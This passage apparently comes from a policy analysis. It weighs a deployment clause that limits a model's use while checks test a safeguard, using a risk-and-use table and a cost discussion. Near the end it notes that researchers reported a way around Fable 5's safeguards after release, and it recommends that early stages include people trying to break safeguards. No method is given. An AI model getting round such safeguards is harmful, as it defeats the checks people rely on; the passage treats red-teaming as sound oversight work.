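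Suppose, as before, that the unguarded model would add 10 units of risk a month at the planned level of use, and that X stops 90 percent of the harm if it works. The table covers the year after X passes. It measures use in months at the planned level, and assumes that the checks reveal a weak safeguard by the end of the first 60 days:

| What happens | Risk under the old clause | Risk under the new clause | Use under the old clause | Use under the new clause |
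|---|---|---|---|---|
| X works and the company keeps to its plan | 12 | 10.2 | 12 months | 10.2 months |
| X works and the company wants three times as many users | 36 | 10.2 | 36 months | 10.2 months |
| X really stops only half of the harm | 60 | 1 | 12 months | 0.2 months |

In the first case, the new clause has no special benefit because it cuts risk and use by the same 15 percent. The second case is risk compensation, which the limit on users prevents by ruling out more than two-thirds of the possible use. If the model is very valuable, that lost use could outweigh the safety gain, so the company needs a way to raise the limit when there is new evidence and outside approval. The clause helps most in the third case. If there is a 10 percent chance that X is this weak, and the company otherwise keeps to its plan, the clause lowers expected risk by 45 percent and expected use by 23 percent.

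The company also pays for the evaluator and the checks, and it may lose customers to a rival during the 60 days. That loss would be smaller if a law imposed the same clause on every leading developer. The clause offers little protection against a rare catastrophe, because 60 days of limited use would probably reveal nothing about that risk.

There is little direct evidence that such wording works. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos-class models in stages, but Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards only after its public release. A small first stage therefore has to include people trying to break the safeguard. Release forecasts that staff wrote before the test would help show whether the clause changed the company's decisions.
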